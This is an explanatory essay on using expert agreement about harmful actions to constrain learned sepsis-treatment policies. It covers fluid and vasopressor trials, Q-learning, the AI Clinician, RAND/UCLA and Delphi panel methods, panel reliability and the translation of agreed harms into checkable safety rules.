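# Using partial expert agreement to constrain learned decision policies in high-stakes settings

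## Learning a treatment policy when the best treatment is disputed

A decision policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. A program can learn one from records of what people did and how things turned out. Training is simplest when an expert can mark each action right or wrong. In some high-stakes fields, no expert can do this because experts disagree about what works best. They may still agree that certain actions are harmful in certain situations, and researchers can use that agreement to limit what the program learns.

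The most explicit attempts concern sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A program learns from hospital records and recommends, every few hours, how much intravenous fluid and how much of a blood-pressure drug to give. When Festor, Jia and colleagues wrote *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), there was no expert consensus on the dose. However, in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of them identified choices they considered unquestionably dangerous, such as leaving profoundly low blood pressure untreated or giving more fluid to a patient who is already overloaded with it.

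### Sepsis and its two treatments

In sepsis, the immune response to an infection damages the patient's own organs. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) cites a World Health Organization count of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths in 2017. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) explains that the blood vessels relax and leak, so blood pressure falls and too little oxygen reaches the tissues. Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the circulation and brings more blood back to the heart. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, narrow the vessels. Doctors track the effect through mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Patients are in septic shock if they need vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 mm Hg or above despite enough fluid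 and also have raised blood lactate. About 40% of them die.

Both fluid and vasopressors can harm patients. Fluid seeps into the lungs and other tissues, and the increase it produces in the heart's output often fades within an hour. McMullan and Silversides describe a trial in over 3,000 severely ill children with fever, in which about 10.5% of those given fluid rapidly died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who were not. Vasopressors can starve tissue of blood, strain the heart and disturb its rhythm. A doctor can therefore do harm by giving too much of either treatment (a harm of commission) or too little (a harm of omission).

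### What the trials and the guideline leave open

Three large randomised trials have compared a restrictive strategy, which uses less fluid and relies more on vasopressors, with a more liberal use of fluid. *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022) reports the CLASSIC trial, which was run in intensive care. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports CLOVERS, which ran at 60 American centres and started earlier, within four hours of finding that the first litres of fluid had not restored blood pressure. ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) started earlier still, in emergency departments, before most patients had received the fluid volume that guidelines recommend.

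| Trial | Patients | Median fluid, restrictive v liberal | Deaths by day 90, restrictive v liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC, Meyhoff and colleagues | 1,554 | 1,798 v 3,811 ml in intensive care | 42.3% v 42.1% |
| CLOVERS, Shapiro and colleagues | 1,563 | 1,267 v 3,400 ml in 24 hours | 14.0% v 14.9% (before return home) |
| ARISE FLUIDS, Peake and colleagues | 963 | 1,140 v 2,248 ml in 24 hours | 16.4% v 14.4% |

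Chance could easily explain all of the differences in deaths. The main outcome of ARISE FLUIDS, days alive and out of hospital, had a median of 76 in both groups. These results do not prove the strategies equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in deaths in CLOVERS runs from 4.4 percentage points fewer under restriction to 2.6 points more, and the one in CLASSIC is wider. In ARISE FLUIDS, 5.0% of the liberal group developed fluid on the lungs as a side effect, against 0.6% of the restrictive group, though Peake and colleagues warn that part of the gap may be reporting bias, since everyone knew which treatment each patient was getting.

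The trial protocols matter here as much as the results. In CLOVERS, doctors could give "rescue" fluid to badly depleted patients in the restrictive group and rescue vasopressors to patients in the liberal group, and they had to stop fluids if signs of overload appeared. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients in either group could receive both treatments at once if their blood pressure became critically low. The investigators were unsure enough about the middle of the treatment range to randomise patients across it, and they wrote the protocols so that neither group had to be treated at the extremes.

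The newest international guideline also leaves part of the treatment open. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), written by a panel of 69 people in 23 countries, suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. For patients whose circulation is still inadequate after that, it suggests "either a liberal or a restrictive" strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. Both suggestions rest on low-certainty evidence. In the guideline's full text, Prescott (2026) notes that the European guideline suggests 30 ml per kilogram as a maximum rather than a minimum, and writes that the timing of vasopressors "remains a topic of debate". ARISE FLUIDS was one of five trials then under way on that question. Its results came out less than three months later, and one of its leaders, Peter Jones, concluded in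 a statement from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient.

The panel is much firmer on other points. It says treatment should begin immediately. It strongly recommends that doctors aim at first for a MAP of 65, and it suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or over. Prescott explains that below a MAP of roughly 60, blood flow to the organs drops along with the pressure.

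### States, actions and the value of a dose

Reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formulation for this problem. At each time step, the patient is in a state *s*, a summary of data such as vital signs and laboratory values. The program picks an action *a*, here a pair of doses. The patient then moves to a new state *s′*, and the program receives a reward *r*, a number that scores what happened. A policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action in each state. The formulation assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which makes the process a Markov decision process.

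A dose can matter long after the step at which a nurse gives it, so the program needs a measure that looks ahead. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, a reward three days away keeps about 83% of its weight.

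Q-learning estimates these values for the best possible policy. It starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions *a′* available in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. If the current estimate for a dose is 40, no reward arrives, and the best action in the next state has a value of 60, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 59.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 41.94. After enough corrections, the estimates for earlier doses also reflect whether the ending was good or bad. The learned policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

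Researchers can't let a program learn by trying out doses on patients, the way it could learn chess by playing millions of games and losing most of them. They instead use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from stored records. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced those records, in this case the clinicians' own decisions. The records don't show what would have happened under a different dose. If the program overestimates the value of an action that clinicians rarely took, it can't gather new experience to correct the error.

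### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system on MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and sorted the patients' conditions into about 750 states. Fluid and vasopressor doses each had five levels, including zero, which makes 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end. It was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not, and a treatment's value could range from −100 to +100.

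Komorowski and colleagues found the policy using policy iteration, an older method related to Q-learning. It estimates from the records how often each action leads from one state to another, computes the value of every action under the current policy, and switches each state to its best action, repeating the last two steps until the policy stops changing. Estimating whether the resulting policy would help patients from records of treatments chosen under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. Yu and Huang describe a continuing debate over whether such estimates support the claims based on them.

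### Why a reward at the end lets dangerous doses through

For several reasons, a program that maximises survival may not learn by itself to avoid dangerous doses.

One problem is that a single reward has to cover many decisions. A patient who spends three days in intensive care passes through 18 four-hour periods. If a doctor gives a bad dose in the fifth and a colleague corrects it in the sixth, the patient may well survive, and the bad dose then appears in the data with a good outcome.

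A more awkward problem is that doctors choose whom to treat. In an invented example, the records for a state with very low blood pressure hold 200 cases in which doctors treated the patient, 120 of whom lived, and ten in which they did not, eight of whom lived. If survival scores +100 and death −100, with no discounting, treatment has a value of 20 and doing nothing has a value of 60, so the program will recommend doing nothing. But doctors may have seen that the ten untreated patients were fairly well, for reasons that the state leaves out. The real records show signs of this. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate.

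The example also rests on only ten cases. An action is *unsupported* in a given state if it is too rare there for its effect to be estimated reliably. The estimated values of unsupported actions vary widely by chance, and because Q-learning takes the maximum, it tends to select actions whose values happen to be overestimated.

Festor and colleagues checked the original AI Clinician against four hazards of under- and overdosing. It chose a hazardous action at 20,079 of 984,269 recorded decision points (about 2.0%), compared with 21,489 (about 2.2%) for the doctors. Training on survival alone therefore produced a policy that chose hazardous actions only slightly less often than the doctors did. Some of the doctors' apparent lapses may also have had reasons that were not recorded in the database.

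Jia and colleagues found a worse pattern in a related system, even though its reward also included intermediate changes in organ failure and lactate. For 35% of test patients, the learned policy jumped at least once between no vasopressor and the highest dose level in a single step. Clinicians did this for 2.6% of patients. Norepinephrine acts so quickly that such a jump can sharply raise or lower blood pressure. The reward did not penalize abrupt changes, and the program chose each dose from the patient's current state alone.

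### Dividing the actions three ways

The remedy suggested by Festor and colleagues' work is to sort the 25 dose combinations in each state by expert agreement. Some are *agreed harms*, meaning that a stated proportion of a defined group of experts judges them harmful in that state. Others are agreed to be acceptable. The rest are *disputed actions*, on which the same experts disagree or are uncertain.

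Each label applies to an action in a particular state, so the same dose can be labelled differently as a patient's condition changes. For a patient with a MAP of 50 and no sign of fluid overload, giving neither fluid nor vasopressor would be an agreed harm. Moderate doses of both together would probably count as acceptable, since the guideline and the ARISE FLUIDS protocol each allow for it in an unstable patient. Whether to rely mainly on fluid or mainly on vasopressors is disputed, and three trials have not settled it. If two days later the same patient has a MAP of 80 and has accumulated many litres of fluid, the largest fluid dose is an agreed harm and giving nothing may be acceptable.

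Expert judgement identifies the actions agreed to be harmful, and the records guide the choice among the rest. "Acceptable" does not mean best, so a policy may still prefer a disputed action to an acceptable one if patients seem to do better on it. A lack of support in the records does not make an action an agreed harm, because doctors may avoid a dose either because it is dangerous or because it is not customary.

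The obvious alternative is to imitate clinicians by learning the behaviour policy and repeating it. This keeps the program close to familiar care, but it also copies clinicians' lapses and habits, which they would not always defend. McMullan and Silversides cite an observational study of intensive-care practice in which half of the patients who had not responded to a first dose of fluid received more. Where doctors differ, an imitator can only reproduce the mixture or follow the majority. Maximising outcome alone, by contrast, means reconsidering questions that experts regard as settled, using records in which the relevant cases are few and unrepresentative.

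The division does not make the estimates for disputed actions more trustworthy, and the gains from choosing better among them may be modest. Neither CLOVERS nor ARISE FLUIDS found a subgroup of patients who clearly did better on one strategy, though the subgroups were small and a policy that adjusts doses every four hours could in principle draw finer distinctions. If those gains are small, most of the benefit has to come from the list of agreed harms. In the York work, clinicians on the research team drew up that list with help from the literature.

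## How expert agreement on harm is measured and how far it can be trusted

When a few clinicians on a project settle a list of agreed harms, nobody can tell how much disagreement would have kept an item off it, or whether clinicians at another hospital would have written the same list. Since the 1980s, medicine has had a formal procedure for finding out where experts agree. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it to measure how often doctors performed unnecessary operations and withheld necessary ones.

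### Rating harm scenario by scenario

Many procedures have no randomised trials, and the trials that exist rarely cover the full range of patients doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that the method therefore combines the available evidence with the judgement of a panel.

The work starts with a literature review, so that all panellists have the same evidence. Meanwhile, clinicians write a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient by the features a doctor would consider. One scenario describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. Scenarios must not overlap, and the patients within each one must be similar enough for a single answer to fit them all.

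Each panellist then rates every scenario from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms of the procedure greatly outweigh its benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Panellists ignore cost and assume an average patient, doctor and hospital.

Panellists rate the scenarios twice, the first time without contact with one another. They then meet for a day or two, and each receives a sheet showing their own ratings beside the spread of everyone's. A moderator, preferably not a specialist in the procedure, steers the discussion towards the scenarios that divided them. Sometimes they find they were picturing different patients, and they split the scenario in two. Each panellist then rates everything again alone. Nobody presses them to agree, because the meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue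 and misunderstanding.

The format suits a learned policy fairly well, since scenarios correspond to states and procedures to actions. But the AI Clinician's roughly 750 states and 25 dose combinations would make about 18,750 items to rate, and Fitch and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 2,000. A sepsis panel would therefore have to rate much broader situations than the ones the program distinguishes.

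### When nine ratings count as agreement

The median of the second-round ratings determines the result, unless the panel disagrees. A median of 1 to 3 makes the procedure inappropriate in that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 7 to 9 makes it appropriate. If the panel disagrees, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. For a panel of nine, the "classic" definitions are:

- **Agreement:** no more than two panellists rate outside the three-point region (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median.
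- **Disagreement:** at least three panellists rate in the 1–3 region and at least three rate in the 7–9 region.

Some sets of ratings meet neither definition, and the median then stands.

Suppose nine specialists rate a large dose of fluid for a patient in a given state, and their ratings are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. The median is 2 and only one rating lies outside the bottom region, so the panel agrees that the dose is inappropriate, which makes it a good candidate for an agreed harm.

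Now suppose the ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 8 and 8. The median is 3, which on its own would also make the dose inappropriate. But three panellists think the dose clearly does more good than harm, so by the classic definition the panel disagrees and the dose is a disputed action. A rule based on the median alone would wrongly forbid it.

That verdict depends on the definition. The same manual offers a newer formula, designed to work for panels of any size, that measures how widely the ratings spread. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles, called the interpercentile range (IPR), and demands a wider spread when the ratings lie far from the middle of the scale. The panel disagrees if

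IPR > 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − midpoint of the IPR|

In the second example the two percentiles are 2.0 and 5.4, so the range is 3.4 and its midpoint is 3.7. The range is below the threshold of 4.3, so the panel no longer counts as disagreeing and the dose is classed as inappropriate. The two definitions rarely conflict in this way. Fitch and colleagues found 96 conflicts in 5,566 scenarios, and they think the newer formula usually gives the more sensible answer. But for a rule that a program will enforce, the classic count seems safer, because under it six experts cannot overrule three who hold the opposite view. A team should choose its definition before it sees the ratings.

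A rating of "inappropriate" identifies a harm of commission. To identify harms of omission, the method adds another round in which panellists rate whether the procedures they found appropriate are also necessary. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small. The median necessity rating must be at least 7, again without disagreement. Leaving very low blood pressure untreated would therefore be an agreed harm only if the panel rated treatment as necessary, not just appropriate.

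### Delphi panels and informal agreement

The RAND/UCLA method is a modified form of Delphi, which RAND researchers created around 1950 to improve forecasts. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe the original in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how their answers compare with the others', and answer again. They repeat this until the answers settle, the group reaches consensus or they complete the planned number of rounds. Anonymity keeps forceful personalities from dominating. The RAND/UCLA panel gives up some of that protection to allow face-to-face discussion, and relies on the moderator to keep the discussion fair.

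A Delphi panel usually tries to bring about consensus, while a RAND/UCLA panel tries to find out whether it exists. In the 2025 Delphi protocol *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines*, a steering committee rewords statements that fall short of 75% agreement and returns them to the panel for another round. A reworded statement may pass because it is more accurate or because it is vaguer, and a vague statement is hard to turn into a test on patient data. The protocol sensibly places statements that never reach the threshold under "Areas of Debate" in the guideline, with no recommendation.

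Delphi studies also vary in how they define consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) reviewed 287 of them and found that 81% used percentage agreement, most often with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. That review excluded studies that did not define consensus, but *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* cites an estimate that they make up roughly 26% of Delphi studies. A few studies set two conditions. The *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly, so that a strongly opposed minority could prevent consensus even when a large majority agreed.

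Informal agreement within a project team, as at York, is quick and cheap, and for extreme cases it may well produce the same answer as a panel. But it leaves no record of dissent, and colleagues who train and work together are likely to share opinions. Even a formal panel's ratings depend on who its members are. Fitch and colleagues report that panels drawn from a single discipline rate more procedures as appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary-care doctors rate it lowest. A list drawn up entirely by intensive-care doctors could likewise reflect that specialty's habits.

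### Which mistake a threshold risks

Requiring more experts to agree before an action is banned lets more real harms through, while requiring fewer bans more useful actions. As a hypothetical example, suppose nine experts err independently, and each has a 90% chance of recognising a certain real harm and a 30% chance of wrongly judging a certain useful action to be harmful.

| Rule for banning an action | "Harmful" votes needed | Chance of banning the real harm | Chance of banning the useful action |
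|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 9 of 9 | 39% | 0.002% |
| Supermajority | 7 of 9 | 95% | 0.4% |
| Median in the 1–3 region | 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 10% |

Requiring unanimity fails to ban the truly harmful action more often than not, because any one of the nine experts can block the ban. The median rule almost always bans it, but also bans one in ten useful actions that are equally easy to misjudge. A supermajority rule does reasonably well on both counts, which helps explain why cut-offs of 70 to 80% are so common.

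If a harmful action is left off the list, the policy may still avoid it, because the records may show that patients who received it did badly. But if a rule bans a useful action, every patient who needs it goes without, and the program gathers no new evidence that could expose the error. This is a reason to set a high threshold for expert agreement wherever a ban is absolute.

The assumption of independence matters more than any figure in the table. Experts read the same textbooks and learn from the same teachers. If all nine have learned the same mistake, they will all vote for it, and raising the threshold will not help much.

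### Whether another panel would agree

Even a well-run panel contains only a few of the experts who could have sat on it. Researchers tested how much the choice of experts matters by convening three separate panels on coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart muscle by surgery or by widening an artery) and three on hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to identify the overuse*, treated the method like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity to overuse is the share of truly inappropriate operations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other operations that it does not flag.

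An earlier paper on the same panels, *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* of Medical Procedures (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998), describes how the researchers assembled them. They drew nine members per panel at random from lists that specialist societies had nominated, balancing the mix of disciplines, and gave each panel the same scenarios. They reported agreement as kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

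κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the panels judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa across three panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse of revascularisation | 68% | 99% | 0.52 |
| Overuse of hysterectomy | 89% | 86% | 0.51 |
| Underuse of revascularisation | 94% | 97% | 0.83 |

For revascularisation, then, a panel misses nearly a third of inappropriate operations but rarely flags an acceptable one, which is tolerable for a list of prohibitions. The hysterectomy figures are more worrying than they look. If 100 of every 1,000 hysterectomies were truly inappropriate, a panel with these error rates would flag 89 of them, but it would also flag 126 of the 900 acceptable ones, so most of its objections would be wrong.

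Shekelle and colleagues had no independent record of which operations were truly inappropriate, so they inferred the error rates statistically from the three panels' ratings. A mistake that all the panels shared would therefore not show up in those rates.

The kappas were only about 0.5, even though any two revascularisation panels agreed on 94 to 96% of scenarios when judging what was inappropriate, because most of that agreement would be expected by chance. If two panels each call 5% of scenarios inappropriate at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47. The panels agree that most operations are acceptable but agree much less about which ones are not, and a list of agreed harms has to specify those.

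When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, while the proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues concluded that the criteria may help to compare populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. A program that rules out a dose at the bedside would be using the criteria alone to direct an individual patient's care.

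Other studies are somewhat more favorable. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed 37 studies of the method in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*. Test-retest reliability, the consistency of repeated ratings, gave kappas of 0.64 to 0.81, and agreement between panels ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. They judged this good enough for studying how rates of surgery vary, which is a less demanding use than issuing prohibitions.

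Panels seem to agree more where trials are plentiful. The hysterectomy panels, which had weaker evidence, agreed on only 70 to 88% of scenarios when judging what was inappropriate. This is a problem for sepsis, where some of the firmest convictions concern situations nobody would test in a trial, such as withholding all treatment from a patient with collapsing blood pressure. But those situations are extreme, and at least some of the inconsistency arises in borderline cases. When a Spanish panel on revascularisation reviewed 90 apparent contradictions among some 2,000 scenarios, it found that a small shift by one or two panellists would have changed the result in most of them. A list limited to clear extremes should therefore be more reproducible than these averages suggest, though only a second panel could confirm it.

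### Agreement as evidence of harm

Expert ratings often serve as "ground truth", the term for the labels machine-learning researchers use to score a model. NOHARM, a test of medical language models, uses them this way. RAND describes its own method as a way to reach "formal agreement about how science should be interpreted in the real world", which is more modest than what "ground truth" suggests, that a panel establishes facts about harm. Fitch and colleagues likewise warn against treating the ratings as a gold standard.

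There is good evidence that expert panels can be right before trials confirm their judgments. In 1984, a panel rated how appropriate carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, was in different clinical scenarios. Only one randomised trial of the operation existed then, and six more followed over the next 14 years. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the panel's ratings with the later trial results. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and contradicted none. Those scenarios covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and the trials did not test the ratings for the rest.

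Beta-blockers are the standard example of experts being wrong. They slow the heart and weaken its contractions, so giving them to patients whose hearts already pumped too weakly looked plainly dangerous. In the 1960s, a medical student who suggested this treatment would have failed the pharmacology exam, according to *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* (Lorenz and Ravens, 2025).

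Finn Waagstein, a young cardiologist in Gothenburg, suspected that stress hormones overwork a failing heart and that beta-blockers might protect it. In 1972 he gave small, repeated doses to a patient with severe heart failure whom nothing else had helped. The patient's heart rate fell from 120 to 70 beats per minute, and the fluid in the lungs began to clear. Senior colleagues had already accused him of risking lives by giving the drugs after heart attacks, and the hospital moved him off the coronary unit. When he and his colleagues published seven cases of heart failure they had treated successfully, critics called them insane and irresponsible. It took almost 20 years to complete a sizeable trial, partly because drug companies did not want to risk the reputation of a profitable class of drugs.

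Doctors regarded beta-blockers as contraindicated in heart failure until the late 1990s, when large trials showed that the drugs reduce deaths. The 2026 review *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports results from two of these trials. In CIBIS-II, with 2,647 patients, 11.8% of those on bisoprolol died, compared with 17.3% on placebo. In MERIT-HF, with 3,991 patients, 7.2% died on metoprolol and 11.0% on placebo. Pooled analyses cited in *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* (2026) found a 30 to 35% relative reduction in deaths among patients whose hearts pump weakly.

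A higher threshold would have done little to prevent this mistake. If Waagstein had sat on a panel of nine, his dissent would have prevented unanimity but would not have changed a supermajority or median result. Offline learning would not have exposed the mistake either. Doctors avoided the drug, so hospital records from 1980 would have included almost no treated patients. A program that obeyed the rule would have added none, so it could not have found the error as Waagstein did, by giving patients the drug despite the rule.

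The experts were partly right, however. *The Use of β-Blockers in Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction* attributes the drugs' slow acceptance to a real danger: they weaken the heart at first, and some patients can deteriorate. Waagstein himself always insisted on raising the dose slowly. The trials contradicted a rule that covered every dose and every stage of the disease, but they probably would not have contradicted a narrower rule against starting an unstable patient on a full dose.

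A single case cannot show how often experts are wrong, and published counts help only partly. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, which are established practices that a trial found to be no better than doing less or than what came before. They found 396 among 3,017 trials, or 13%, in addition to 146 they had listed earlier. The share is about 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. Of the 396 reversals, 45 were in critical care. A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 among 1,542 trials, or 4%.

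The reversals do not show that a quarter of agreed harms are false, because researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, and systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. More importantly, doctors adopted nearly all of these practices because they expected them to help. Beta-blockers are the opposite case, since doctors avoided them because they expected harm. Errors of that kind are hard to count because few people will fund or approve a trial of a treatment that everyone considers dangerous.

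The reversals do bear directly on rules about omission. Withholding a treatment is harmful only if the treatment works, and trials have often overturned the belief that a treatment works. Trials could similarly undermine a safety rule that penalised a policy for giving less than the guideline's 30 ml of fluid per kilogram. They are less likely to undermine a rule against leaving profoundly low blood pressure untreated, because that rule does not depend on any one treatment being the right one.

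### Grading, dating and revising the rules

Defenders of expert rules can accept all this and still argue that rules need not be permanent. A team can record the grade of the evidence, the panel's ratings and the date of the vote with each rule, and revise the rule when new trial results are published. Fitch and colleagues treat outdated criteria as a continuing problem for their method and suggest updating them electronically as evidence appears. They also propose letting doctors depart from a recommendation if they record a reason. A central group would then study the departures and could add the common ones as new options.

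The proposal partly addresses the beta-blocker case. A grade would have shown that the old prohibition rested on pharmacological reasoning and that no trial had counted deaths. Recorded departures from several hospitals might also have been harder to dismiss than Waagstein's early reports, which sceptical cardiologists attributed to spontaneous recovery. But departures can be recorded only if someone is allowed to depart from the rule. If a program applies the rule automatically and the staff follow the program, there are no departures to study.

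Grades don't show whether doctors have seen a harm or only inferred it. The rule against leaving a patient's blood pressure to collapse would also get a low grade, since no ethics committee would approve the trial that could raise it, so it might look no better supported than the rule against beta-blockers. But when blood pressure collapses, doctors see the harm at the bedside within hours. With beta-blockers, they saw a real but temporary worsening and took it as a sign of how patients would fare over years. For each harm its members agree on, a panel could ask them whether they have seen the outcome itself or are inferring it from an earlier sign, and could review the inferred harms sooner.

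## Turning an agreed harm into a rule a program can check

A panel can agree that leaving profoundly low blood pressure untreated is harmful without agreeing on how low is "profoundly low", how long it must go untreated, or how little fluid counts as no treatment. A program can't apply the judgement until someone sets a number for each. Festor and colleagues took their procedure for doing this from safety engineering, a field that developed around hazards such as those in chemical plants and on railways.

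### From hazard to requirement

They followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages run from defining what the program is for to testing it in use. Together, the stages produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

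In the first two stages, a team turns hazards into rules. It starts with what could go wrong in the whole system, including its people, and asks how the program's output could contribute. It then writes a requirement that would apply whatever technology did the job, and translates that requirement into something measurable in the program. The team uses expert review or simulation to check that the measurable version still serves the requirement's purpose.

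Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the case of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign. They require the car's object detector to find a stop sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it, and to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. They then restate these requirements, and one about the sign's position, as a minimum score that developers can compute, a mean average precision of 0.90. People who worry about collisions don't think in those terms. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the requirement states a "semantic gap", and they expect it to widen as programs take over decisions that people used to make by judgement.

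Engineers find hazards by going through a process step by step and asking how each step could deviate from the plan. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did this for vasopressors in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, using the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. "Omission" gave the hazard that a patient receives no vasopressor, "late" gave a delay, and "incorrect" gave three hazards, including a sudden change between consecutive doses. They did not apply "early" because researchers were still studying whether starting vasopressors sooner helps, so this disputed action stayed off the list of hazards.

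They then traced each hazard to its causes. A sudden change of dose had 19 causes, from a kinked line to a doctor accepting bad advice. Only five concerned the program's design and training, and a rule built into the program can do little about the other 14.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the right hazards without clinicians. Jia, Lawton and colleagues had one intensive-care consultant on their team of five. One consultant is enough to catch an engineer's misunderstanding, but not to show that experts agree.

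### Four unsafe scenarios

According to the University of York account, the safety analysis of the AI Clinician started from the fact that no hard-coded rule prevented the system from choosing an obviously dangerous dose. Festor and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of either treatment. Expert clinicians refined these scenarios over several rounds, within the limits of what the records contained.

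In Scenario A, the hazard is sustained, untreated low blood pressure, which can lead to organ failure and death. The unsafe scenario is giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid. The program checks whether a decision point in the records has a MAP below 55, no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour.

| Unsafe scenario | Test on the records | Decision points at risk (of 984,269) | Clinicians did the "unsafe" thing |
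|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite low blood pressure | MAP < 55; no vasopressor; fluid ≤ 20 ml/hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B. Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | MAP > 95; vasopressor > 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | MAP ≤ 55; CVP ≤ 5; no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
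| D. Maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of overload | MAP ≥ 75; CVP ≥ 15; fluid balance > 10 litres; fluid > 240 ml/hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, measured in mm Hg. Fluid balance is the patient's recorded fluid intake minus output.

A and C are harms of omission, and B and D are harms of commission. The set has no rule on delay or sudden dose changes. Festor and colleagues also name hazards that a finished system should cover, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs.

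As worded, C isn't quite a subset of A, although they describe it as one. A doctor who gives a vasopressor and no fluid to a patient with a MAP of 52 and a CVP of 4 breaks C without breaking A. Relying on vasopressors instead of fluid is disputed, so C is less clear-cut than A, even though the low CVP suggests this patient is short of fluid.

A violation rate depends heavily on its denominator. Doctors broke a rule at about 2.2% of all decision points, but at most of those points no rule could apply. Among the roughly 158,000 where one could, the rate was about 14%. Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the breaches, so the overall rate mostly measures how often doctors left low blood pressure untreated. The four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total Festor and colleagues give. Decisions that broke two rules at once could explain a difference, but one this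 round looks more like an addition error.

### What the numbers leave out

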